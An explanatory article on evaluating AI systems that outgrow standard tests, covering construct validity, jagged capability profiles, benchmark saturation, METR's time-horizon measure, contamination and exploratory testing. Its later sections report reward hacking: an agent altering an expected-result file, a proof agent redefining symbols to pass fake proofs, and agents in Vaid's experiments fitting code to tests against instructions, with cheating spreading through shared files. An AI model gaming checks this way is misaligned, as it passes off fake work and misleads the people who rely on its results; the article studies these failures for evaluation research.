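# How to evaluate AI systems that standard tests no longer fit

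## What makes an AI system hard to test

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Most current work concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and that people now use to answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer. Evaluators have borrowed many of their tests from school and professional exams. Those tests work less well for a system that gets nearly every question right, or that has a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has.

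### From a score to a claim about ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. They usually want to measure a construct, a general ability such as planning or analogical reasoning that can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a benchmark connects tasks to a construct with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule is exact match, so an answer counts only if it agrees with the key. People then use the percentage of correct answers to claim that the model reasons well or badly about mathematics.

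Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects what the test is meant to measure and nothing else. On a reasoning test, a model can lose marks because it puts a correct answer in the wrong format, or gain them because its training text included the problems. In both cases the score is a poor measure of the model's reasoning. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

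Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that an inference from a score always presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task. The amount of theory needed depends on the claim. Claiming that a model solves nine in ten problems of a given kind requires little more than a fair sample of such problems, while claiming that it is generally intelligent requires an account of how those problems bear on everything else it might do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that more abstract claims require more evidence and can fail at more points.

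### The linear picture of intelligence

Testing AI systems would be fairly simple if all intelligent beings fell on one line from less to more intelligent, as most people assume, often without stating it. Almost any good test would then place a system on the line, and its position would predict its other abilities. In this picture, narrow AI, such as a chess program that may beat every human player but can do nothing else, is at the low end. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at roughly the human level, and superintelligence, which exceeds people in practically every domain, is beyond it.

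In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this picture, beginning with its use of human ability as the standard. That standard shifts, since mastery of chess counted as one of the highest intellectual achievements until machines managed it. It is vague, because nobody can say how a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities compares with a person's. It also favours whatever our own species happens to do well. People acquire language easily, but they handle abstract logic badly, read slowly and hold very little in working memory. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why they should not be the standard.

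Their deeper objection is to the line itself, so a better choice of mark would not solve the problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. No finite system succeeds at everything, so generality comes in degrees, along a huge number of dimensions. Reducing it to a single number requires listing the kinds of goal and environment and then weighting them, and there is no neutral way to do either. One scheme might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about as plausible, might give a very different figure. People would not score well on an unbiased list, because they fail at nearly all their plans in environments such as the deep sea or interstellar space.

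On this view, a single test is not enough to judge a system's general abilities. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level AGI, because performance on the puzzles correlates with wider abilities only in humans, if at all. They also argue that a bizarre failure on an easy task does not, by itself, show that a system lacks general intelligence.

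### Strange intelligence and jagged profiles

They replace the line with a comparison to human intelligence. Familiar intelligence resembles typical human intelligence, while strange intelligence has a different pattern of abilities and inabilities. Strangeness is a matter of degree. An octopus's intelligence is stranger to us than a dog's, and AI is stranger than either. The strangeness can appear within a single skill. Schwitzgebel introduced Chilson's idea in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), using the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at go by four games to one in 2016. It won partly through moves that experts thought bizarre, and in the game it lost, it made mistakes typical of simple computer programs.

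An AI system is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so using the same cognitive mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. An image classifier may label ordinary photographs much as people would while relying on features people can't see, so adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes, can mislead it.

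Evaluators who only want to predict a system's behaviour still benefit from knowing how it works inside. A driving examiner watches a learner for half an hour and expects the skill to carry over to other roads, because the examiner knows roughly how people drive. When the mechanism is unfamiliar, the same half hour of good driving gives less reason to expect good driving elsewhere. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current AI systems lack many of the processes behind human performance, so our intuitions about how their behaviour carries over from task to task are badly wrong.

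Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, in which another philosopher, Schneider (2024), calls today's language models savant systems because they have extreme abilities relative to people, along with significant deficits. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", a system that performs cognitive tasks as well as a normal human does. A language model that overcame all its faults would still not be strict AGI, because it would be too good at some things. No person can write a ten-page paper in seconds, and no developer would weaken that skill to satisfy a definition. AI could therefore reach superintelligence without passing through a humanlike stage, and observers who wait for that stage may fail to recognize superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the argument but are uneasy about the word "savant", which recalls a stereotype of autistic people.

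AI researchers more often speak of jaggedness, a pattern of abilities in which a system far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an early use of the image, from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. In that experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and degraded it on others that appeared similar. In *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2026) writes that one human skill can often predict similar skills, but that this does not hold for AI.

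In an often-repeated comparison, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, yet the best model on ClockBench read analog clocks correctly about half the time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People scored 90.1%, according to the summary by UNU, the United Nations University. The model's clock score dates from early 2026, and the two results may come from different models.

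Random testing can miss failures on rare inputs, as one network with a fully known training set shows. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The network solved all but two of 3,000 new scrambled boards. But it failed on a board one move from completion and on a finished board, where it only had to stop, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Only about one in three million boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million random boards used for training probably included none of them. An evaluator who also drew boards at random would have reported 99.9% accuracy and missed these failures.

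### The case for a single number

By contrast, psychologists have more than a century of data about people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later research, reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), found that one general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. It also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. The general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another.

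The last figure bears on the charge of arbitrariness because, if abilities rise and fall together, two evaluators can choose different tasks and weights and still rank people almost identically. Critics of *g* reply that the correlations need not come from a single underlying capacity, since tests may draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, or abilities may strengthen one another as a person develops. That matters for explaining intelligence, but a score can be predictive even when the cause of the correlations is unknown. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that a linear scale loses information to the extent that correlations among the dimensions are weak, and whether they are weak among AI models is an empirical question.

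Scores on existing benchmarks are strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using 96 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the mean rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu then rescaled the benchmarks to have equal variance and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum captured 79.4% of the total variance, whereas it would have captured little more than a twelfth if the benchmarks were unrelated.

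Zhu also held out one benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, a simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, so a single number does predict a lot. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the average did better under a different family of statistical models.

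Part of the correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Krakauer, with a much smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, found that one component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he removed the time trend. He notes two other features that human testing lacks: models learn from overlapping texts, and developers work to raise scores on benchmarks they know. The choice of benchmarks also contributes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor behind 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

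How well the number predicts performance beyond those benchmarks depends on why scores rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers invest in all of them at once. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark data. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component of the scores. Anthropic's Claude models of the time stood out on this component because they were good at agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right,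 a general score is a poor guide to performance on a task that no developer has worked on.

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so even a deep one would not rule out jagged profiles. If every model on a leaderboard failed Bhatia's finished puzzle, the puzzle would not distinguish between models and so would not change the correlations. The general score would still rank the models well, but it would not reveal the shared failure. The correlation data therefore weaken Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case when the aim is to rank current models on the usual kinds of task, but the data do little to place people and models on one scale or to show how a model will do on a task unlike any in the benchmarks.

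### When standard tests stop applying

An AI system can be too capable for a test to measure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of preprints on 372 open mathematical problems, 63% of them full solutions. A school competition cannot show how far such a system's ability exceeds the level of the hardest question. Tests also become less precise before systems reach the maximum score. In a toy calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics benchmark determines a model's general capability to within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's scale, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

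Other tests still leave room for higher scores, but their makers assumed that a human would take them. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

Sometimes nobody has a test for what the system does. When the mathematician Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, he had no crisp classification of the problems that suit language models. Without one, an evaluator cannot put together a representative set of such problems, and so has only a list of successes rather than a score.

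## Checking whether an existing test still works

Before building a new test, an evaluator usually checks whether an existing one still works, because it already has scores from earlier systems, and often from people, for comparison. The easiest check is whether scores have reached the ceiling. The evaluator then looks for contamination, training on similar tasks, shortcuts in the items, and assumptions that hold only for people.

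### The ceiling

A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them or put an upper limit on their abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that tests also fail to distinguish models at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, just as a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Evaluators can compare models only while their scores lie between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

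Evaluators can judge whether a test is saturated by checking whether a competent person could pass the items that the best system still fails. An average score is not enough, because tests contain wrong answer keys and impossible tasks. A system that scores 98% may already pass every valid item.

A system can get a perfect score on a small test and still fail many similar tasks. Suppose it passes 12 of 12 tasks drawn at random from a larger class. If its true pass rate for the class is p, the probability of passing all 12 is p^12. This equals 5% when p is 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78, so at 95% confidence the system may still fail up to 22% of tasks in the class. By the same arithmetic, a system that fails all 12 may still pass up to 22% of tasks in the class.

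Tighter limits need far more tasks. To show that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need 299 passes in a row. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Running the same 12 tasks many times is no substitute. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further runs would mostly have repeated the earlier results.

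### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure of progress, the 50% time horizon, has been reaching its upper limit since early 2026. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. The length indicates the task's difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. Each AI agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. The formula that METR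 gives is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the curve gives a 98% chance on a one-minute task and 40% on a 24-hour task, and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

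METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Failures on long tasks lower the right-hand side of the curve. If an agent passed everything, a larger h would always fit the results better, and no finite estimate would exist. If it fails only a few tasks, an estimate exists but depends heavily on those few. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data with replacement and refitting the curve each time. Some samples leave out most of the failed tasks, which makes the estimated horizon much longer.

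Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to a nearly saturated benchmark and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The benchmark had no task longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was more than twice the length of any task the model had attempted.

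The estimate had also become sensitive to results that should hardly matter. METR refitted the curve after changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Enough failures on long tasks would have limited this effect.

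METR had enlarged the suite only weeks earlier. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The larger suite narrowed the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval was wider again for Opus 4.6.

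On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result usually quoted for that model, "at least 16 hours", is the same as this limit, so it doesn't show how much longer the tasks would have to be before the model usually failed.

METR's latest position, set out by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new tasks, models such as OpenAI's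 GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of work models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR has therefore extended the test's range partly by using estimates instead of timing people.

Those estimates are rough. In METR's analysis of the earlier suite, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

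METR's data are good evidence of how fast AI agents have improved but much weaker evidence of what any one agent can do, because errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed how uncertain the human times are and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

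### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its items, or close variants of them, appear in a system's training data. A developer can search the data for long passages shared with the test. Outsiders usually can't, so they look for indirect signs. A model may complete an item from its opening words, or score lower on a held-out set, whose items are kept private so that systems can't be trained on them, than on the public test. Outsiders can also compare the model's scores on old items and on new ones written after its training, provided that the new items are equally hard.

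METR could make such a comparison because about 15% of its tasks were public. When METR excluded them, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are in METR's suite. On four of those five, the previous Claude model succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%.

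The other evidence points away from contamination, even though the drop looks like a sign of it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimizing a piece of code. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. New private optimization tasks could resolve the question, because a model that had merely seen the public tasks would do badly on the new ones.

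A second kind of evidence is output that includes details of a test missing from the instructions. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People see the grids in colour, but language models receive them as tables of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in its analysis of the 2025 results that its instructions to Google's Gemini 3 mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 still used the correct colours for the digits in its reasoning, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

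The colour code and many of the puzzles are public, so Gemini 3 could have learned the code without seeing any of the private items. It is also unclear from the evidence how many points this familiarity added. An evaluator could estimate that by presenting the same puzzles in an unfamiliar code, such as letters instead of digits, and measuring how far the score falls.

### Training on look-alike tasks

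A held-out set gives no protection when the developer has trained a system on thousands of similar tasks. Developers now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. This works best when a program can check the answer, and METR observes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark therefore has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

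Such training is harmless if the evaluator only wants to know how the system does on tasks of that kind. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict performance on other work, because the training may have raised the score without improving the broader ability.

A test may no longer work if models do better on it than on comparable work in another format. METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original suite. Neither gap proves that training inflated the scores, because the less tidy work may be harder. If people do about equally well in both formats but the model doesn't, practice on the test's format becomes the more likely explanation.

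### Shortcuts and broken items

A shortcut is a way to get an item right without the ability it is meant to test. In multiple-choice tests, the correct option may be the longest or the most carefully worded. An evaluator can detect this by giving the system the options without the question. With four options, a score well above 25% means the options reveal some of the answers.

For agents that write and run code, the usual shortcut is reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. For example, an agent might alter the file that holds the expected result. Evaluators can't detect this from the score alone, so someone has to read what the agent did. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them.

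Faulty items can also lower a score, and they matter more as a test saturates. If 3% of a 228-task suite is broken, about seven tasks are impossible to pass. Those seven make little difference for a model that fails 100 tasks, but they are half the failures of a model that fails only 14, so any estimate of that model's upper limit will depend on them.

### Assumptions that hold only for people

Some tests have none of these faults, but their scores still don't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the average and 130 as roughly the top 2%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the score predicts wider abilities in AI as it does in people. An evaluator can test this by checking whether models with higher IQ scores also do better on tasks unlike the puzzles. It is also worth checking whether models fail the same items that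 most people fail. If a model passes the items that are hardest for people and fails some of the easiest, its total score no longer has its usual meaning.

Professional exams leave out whatever nearly every candidate can already do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation with a client or noticing that a page is missing from a file. A pass is evidence that a person is ready to practise only because examiners can assume the person has those abilities. They can't assume that an AI system has them, so evaluators need to test the omitted abilities directly.

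METR's time horizon also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing METR's fixed relationship between human time and AI difficulty with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range (on a logarithmic scale of human time) but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

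The relationship also varies by subject. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly track the hours of work. Human time measures difficulty reasonably well for software tasks like METR's, but an evaluator has to check this again in another field.

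### Why safety policies need upper bounds

A test that can no longer show what a system is unable to do causes particular trouble for safety decisions. Leading AI developers have adopted policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. To release a model without those safeguards, a developer has to argue that the model is below that level, which requires an upper bound on its capability.

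A lower bound on a system's capability is easier to establish than an upper bound, because one genuine success shows that the system can do a task. An upper bound has to come from failures on tasks that any system capable of the dangerous activity would pass, and the evaluator must have made a serious effort to get the system's best performance. If the system passes every task, the test can't provide an upper bound. The passes don't show that the system is dangerous either, since the tasks may be much easier than the real activity.

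OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they might help someone create a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took precautions with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, though none of the three companies had proved that its model was dangerous.

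Evaluators can also rely on expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for the ability to automate research, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not. The researchers knew the work well, but they worked for the company whose model was under review, and outsiders cannot rerun a survey as they could a benchmark.

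Outside reviewers can see more if a developer gives them access, but they may not be able to publish what they see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. A public test with a limit fixed in advance would have let readers check the conclusion and compare Anthropic with its competitors.

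Some evaluators expect bounding tests to run out altogether, and the arithmetic of time horizons supports this. If models' time horizons double every four months, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon lasts about eight months. The next suite, with tasks four times as long, will also last about eight months, but timing people on it will cost about four times as much. Timing three experts on each of 40 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and test-makers would have to finish before models could do the tasks.

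Cheaper methods may ease part of the problem. In the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a reply to the critics concedes that the older suite cannot measure Opus 4.6 accurately and lists some alternatives, such as having AI judges estimate how hard tasks are or observing how people use AI at work. Many of these methods would not give results in human hours, so METR might be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive without knowing whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

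Another objection is that the best models still fail some tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in separate tests on real work at Epoch AI, none of six leading models met the organization's standard for an employee. These failures are good evidence that current models are limited at work that depends on judgement. But METR's judgement tasks are few, and 12 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of 22%. The limit also wouldn't apply to a dangerous activity that needs little judgement. The case that tests are running out is therefore strong for fixed tests with automatic scoring, and considerably weaker for tests that people have to grade.

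### Repairing, extending or abandoning a test

Repairing a test makes sense when particular items are faulty. In its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat. After any such change, the evaluator has to rerun earlier systems. Switching to the new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some were no longer available, so repairing a test is safer while the old systems still exist.

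Extending a test is the better choice when its items are sound and the ability it measures is still of interest, but the best systems fail few of the items. The work has to begin well before scores reach the maximum, since new tasks take months to make. Some systems should take both versions so that the results can be linked. Ho and colleagues apply this idea across different benchmarks, using a statistical model to place the results on one scale, so that systems can still be compared over time after individual tests saturate. But their method still needs some test on which the newest system scores in the middle, because perfect scores alone can't show how good that system is.

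Adding items to a test will not help when the problem is its format. If developers have trained their systems on a whole style of puzzle, new puzzles in that style will have the same weakness, and ARC Prize moved from static grids to unfamiliar interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. Similarly, harder questions will not fix an IQ scale that fails to predict other abilities in AI. Even then, the evaluator may need to give up only one use of the test. METR's older suite cannot measure a time horizon far above 16 hours, but it still works well for finding out whether a small, cheap model has a horizon of two hours or four.

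## Searching for abilities and weaknesses nobody thought to test

Evaluators can only build a benchmark for an ability they have already thought of. With an unfamiliar system, they first need to explore, watching it in many situations to identify suspected abilities and weaknesses that they can measure later. They can observe the system without giving it a task, let people from different fields try whatever they like with it, or have one AI model invent tasks for another.

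### Field observation

Biologists who meet an unfamiliar animal usually begin by watching it. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying AI systems in the same way. According to the paper, most people who studied these systems had also built them, and they mainly checked whether a system did its intended job. Few of these builders had training in experimental design, sampling or causal inference.

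Rahwan and colleagues adapted four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour, concerning its mechanism, development, function and evolution. If a language model invents references, for example, an evaluator would ask which inputs trigger this, what in training produced it, why users or companies keep models that do it, and which earlier design choices led to it. The evaluator can compare one system across several conditions, or several systems under the same conditions.

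*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) applied the approach to 13 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent controlled a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. Its instructions described it as curious but gave it no task. It could walk, jump, and carry or throw a few objects. Its working context was cleared every hour, so it kept notes in text files.

The researchers recorded the state of the island and the agents' reasoning, actions and notes. They then replayed the recordings and listed the activities that recurred, which biologists call an ethogram. A language model used the list to label every run, which let the researchers compare the agents. In *TerraLingua*, a 2026 study of simulated agent populations, the labelling model also checks its labels against the raw log.

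The agents built towers, arranged cubes into pictures and played a kind of bowling. Six of them discovered that they could throw a cube much higher while jumping than from the ground. The designers hadn't known their simulator allowed this, so they could not have planned a test for it.

Any fixed list of activities will miss behaviour that doesn't fit its categories. Inferring that a system can't do something because it didn't do it is also risky. One of the 13 agents never stepped onto a raised platform, although it ran on the same model as the others. Someone who watched only that agent might have concluded that the model could not climb.

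### Free probing by people

When a new model comes out, people try their favourite puzzles and trick questions on it. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) notes that users often discover surprising failures this way, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

An evaluator can organize this search by recruiting people who notice different things. A nurse and an accountant will ask different questions, and each will catch errors the other would miss in a fluent answer. The testers should work alone at first, because people who see one another's discoveries tend to repeat them. Before reading each reply, they write down what they expect, since it is easy to feel afterwards that a result was surprising. They save every exchange, including the dull ones. Finally, they swap findings and look for ordinary explanations for them.

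Human probing is slow, and its coverage depends on who takes part. Its main advantage is that an expert can often judge an answer to a hard question when no scoring program exists.

### Automated discovery

Lu and colleagues automated much of this trial and error. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, and the same model can fill both roles. The program starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample from the archive and proposes a new task family, which is several tasks of one kind with instructions and a scoring method. It then corrects errors in the proposal and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.

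Next, the program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist decides whether the proposed task is interestingly new compared with them. If it is, the subject attempts the task several times. A program scores tasks that have a single correct answer, and a language model judges the rest. Completed tasks go into the archive, with consistent successes recorded as abilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

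In the main run, OpenAI's GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds it had produced 1,330 new task families in 25 broad groups, at a cost of about ten cents each. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks they saw clear and valid. Compared with the reviewers' own judgements, the automatic judge had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that reviewers also passed with the share of reviewers' passes that the judge also passed. The judge was slightly lenient and agreed less with reviewers on very difficult tasks.

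The choice of scientist had a large effect. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist and GPT-4o still as subject, the method found 2,873 new task families in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or interdisciplinary. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes a later system in which a model divided mathematics into 78 abilities and wrote 8,529 tasks. To avoid testing everything, the system places the abilities on a map, with similar descriptions close together. It estimates the tested model's score on untested abilities from their neighbours, then tests where the estimate is least certain. This assumes that related abilities have similar scores. Models with jagged profiles often fail at one ability in an area where they otherwise do well, and the system could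 miss such failures.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) develop models and tasks together in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their program merges existing models into new ones, while a larger model writes harder tasks as the population of models improves. The program discards any task that no model solves, which removes impossible tasks but also hides weaknesses that all the models share.

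### Groups of agents

Evaluators usually explore one system at a time, but people increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working together on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the checker accept a trivial statement in place of an unproved conjecture. A shared library stored every accepted proof, and other agents found the fraudulent ones there. About 24% of the agents audited fake proofs, warned others or otherwise objected, according to tbreak, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

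Observation alone can't establish how far such behaviour spreads from one agent to another. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. To tell whether seeing exploits leads agents to cheat or whether agents already trying to cheat find the exploits, an experimenter has to control which agents see them.

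*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent that passed every test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

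When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the file. Adding the first one raised cheating from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

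Some of the cheating in teams did not depend on teammates. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file and without the sentence.

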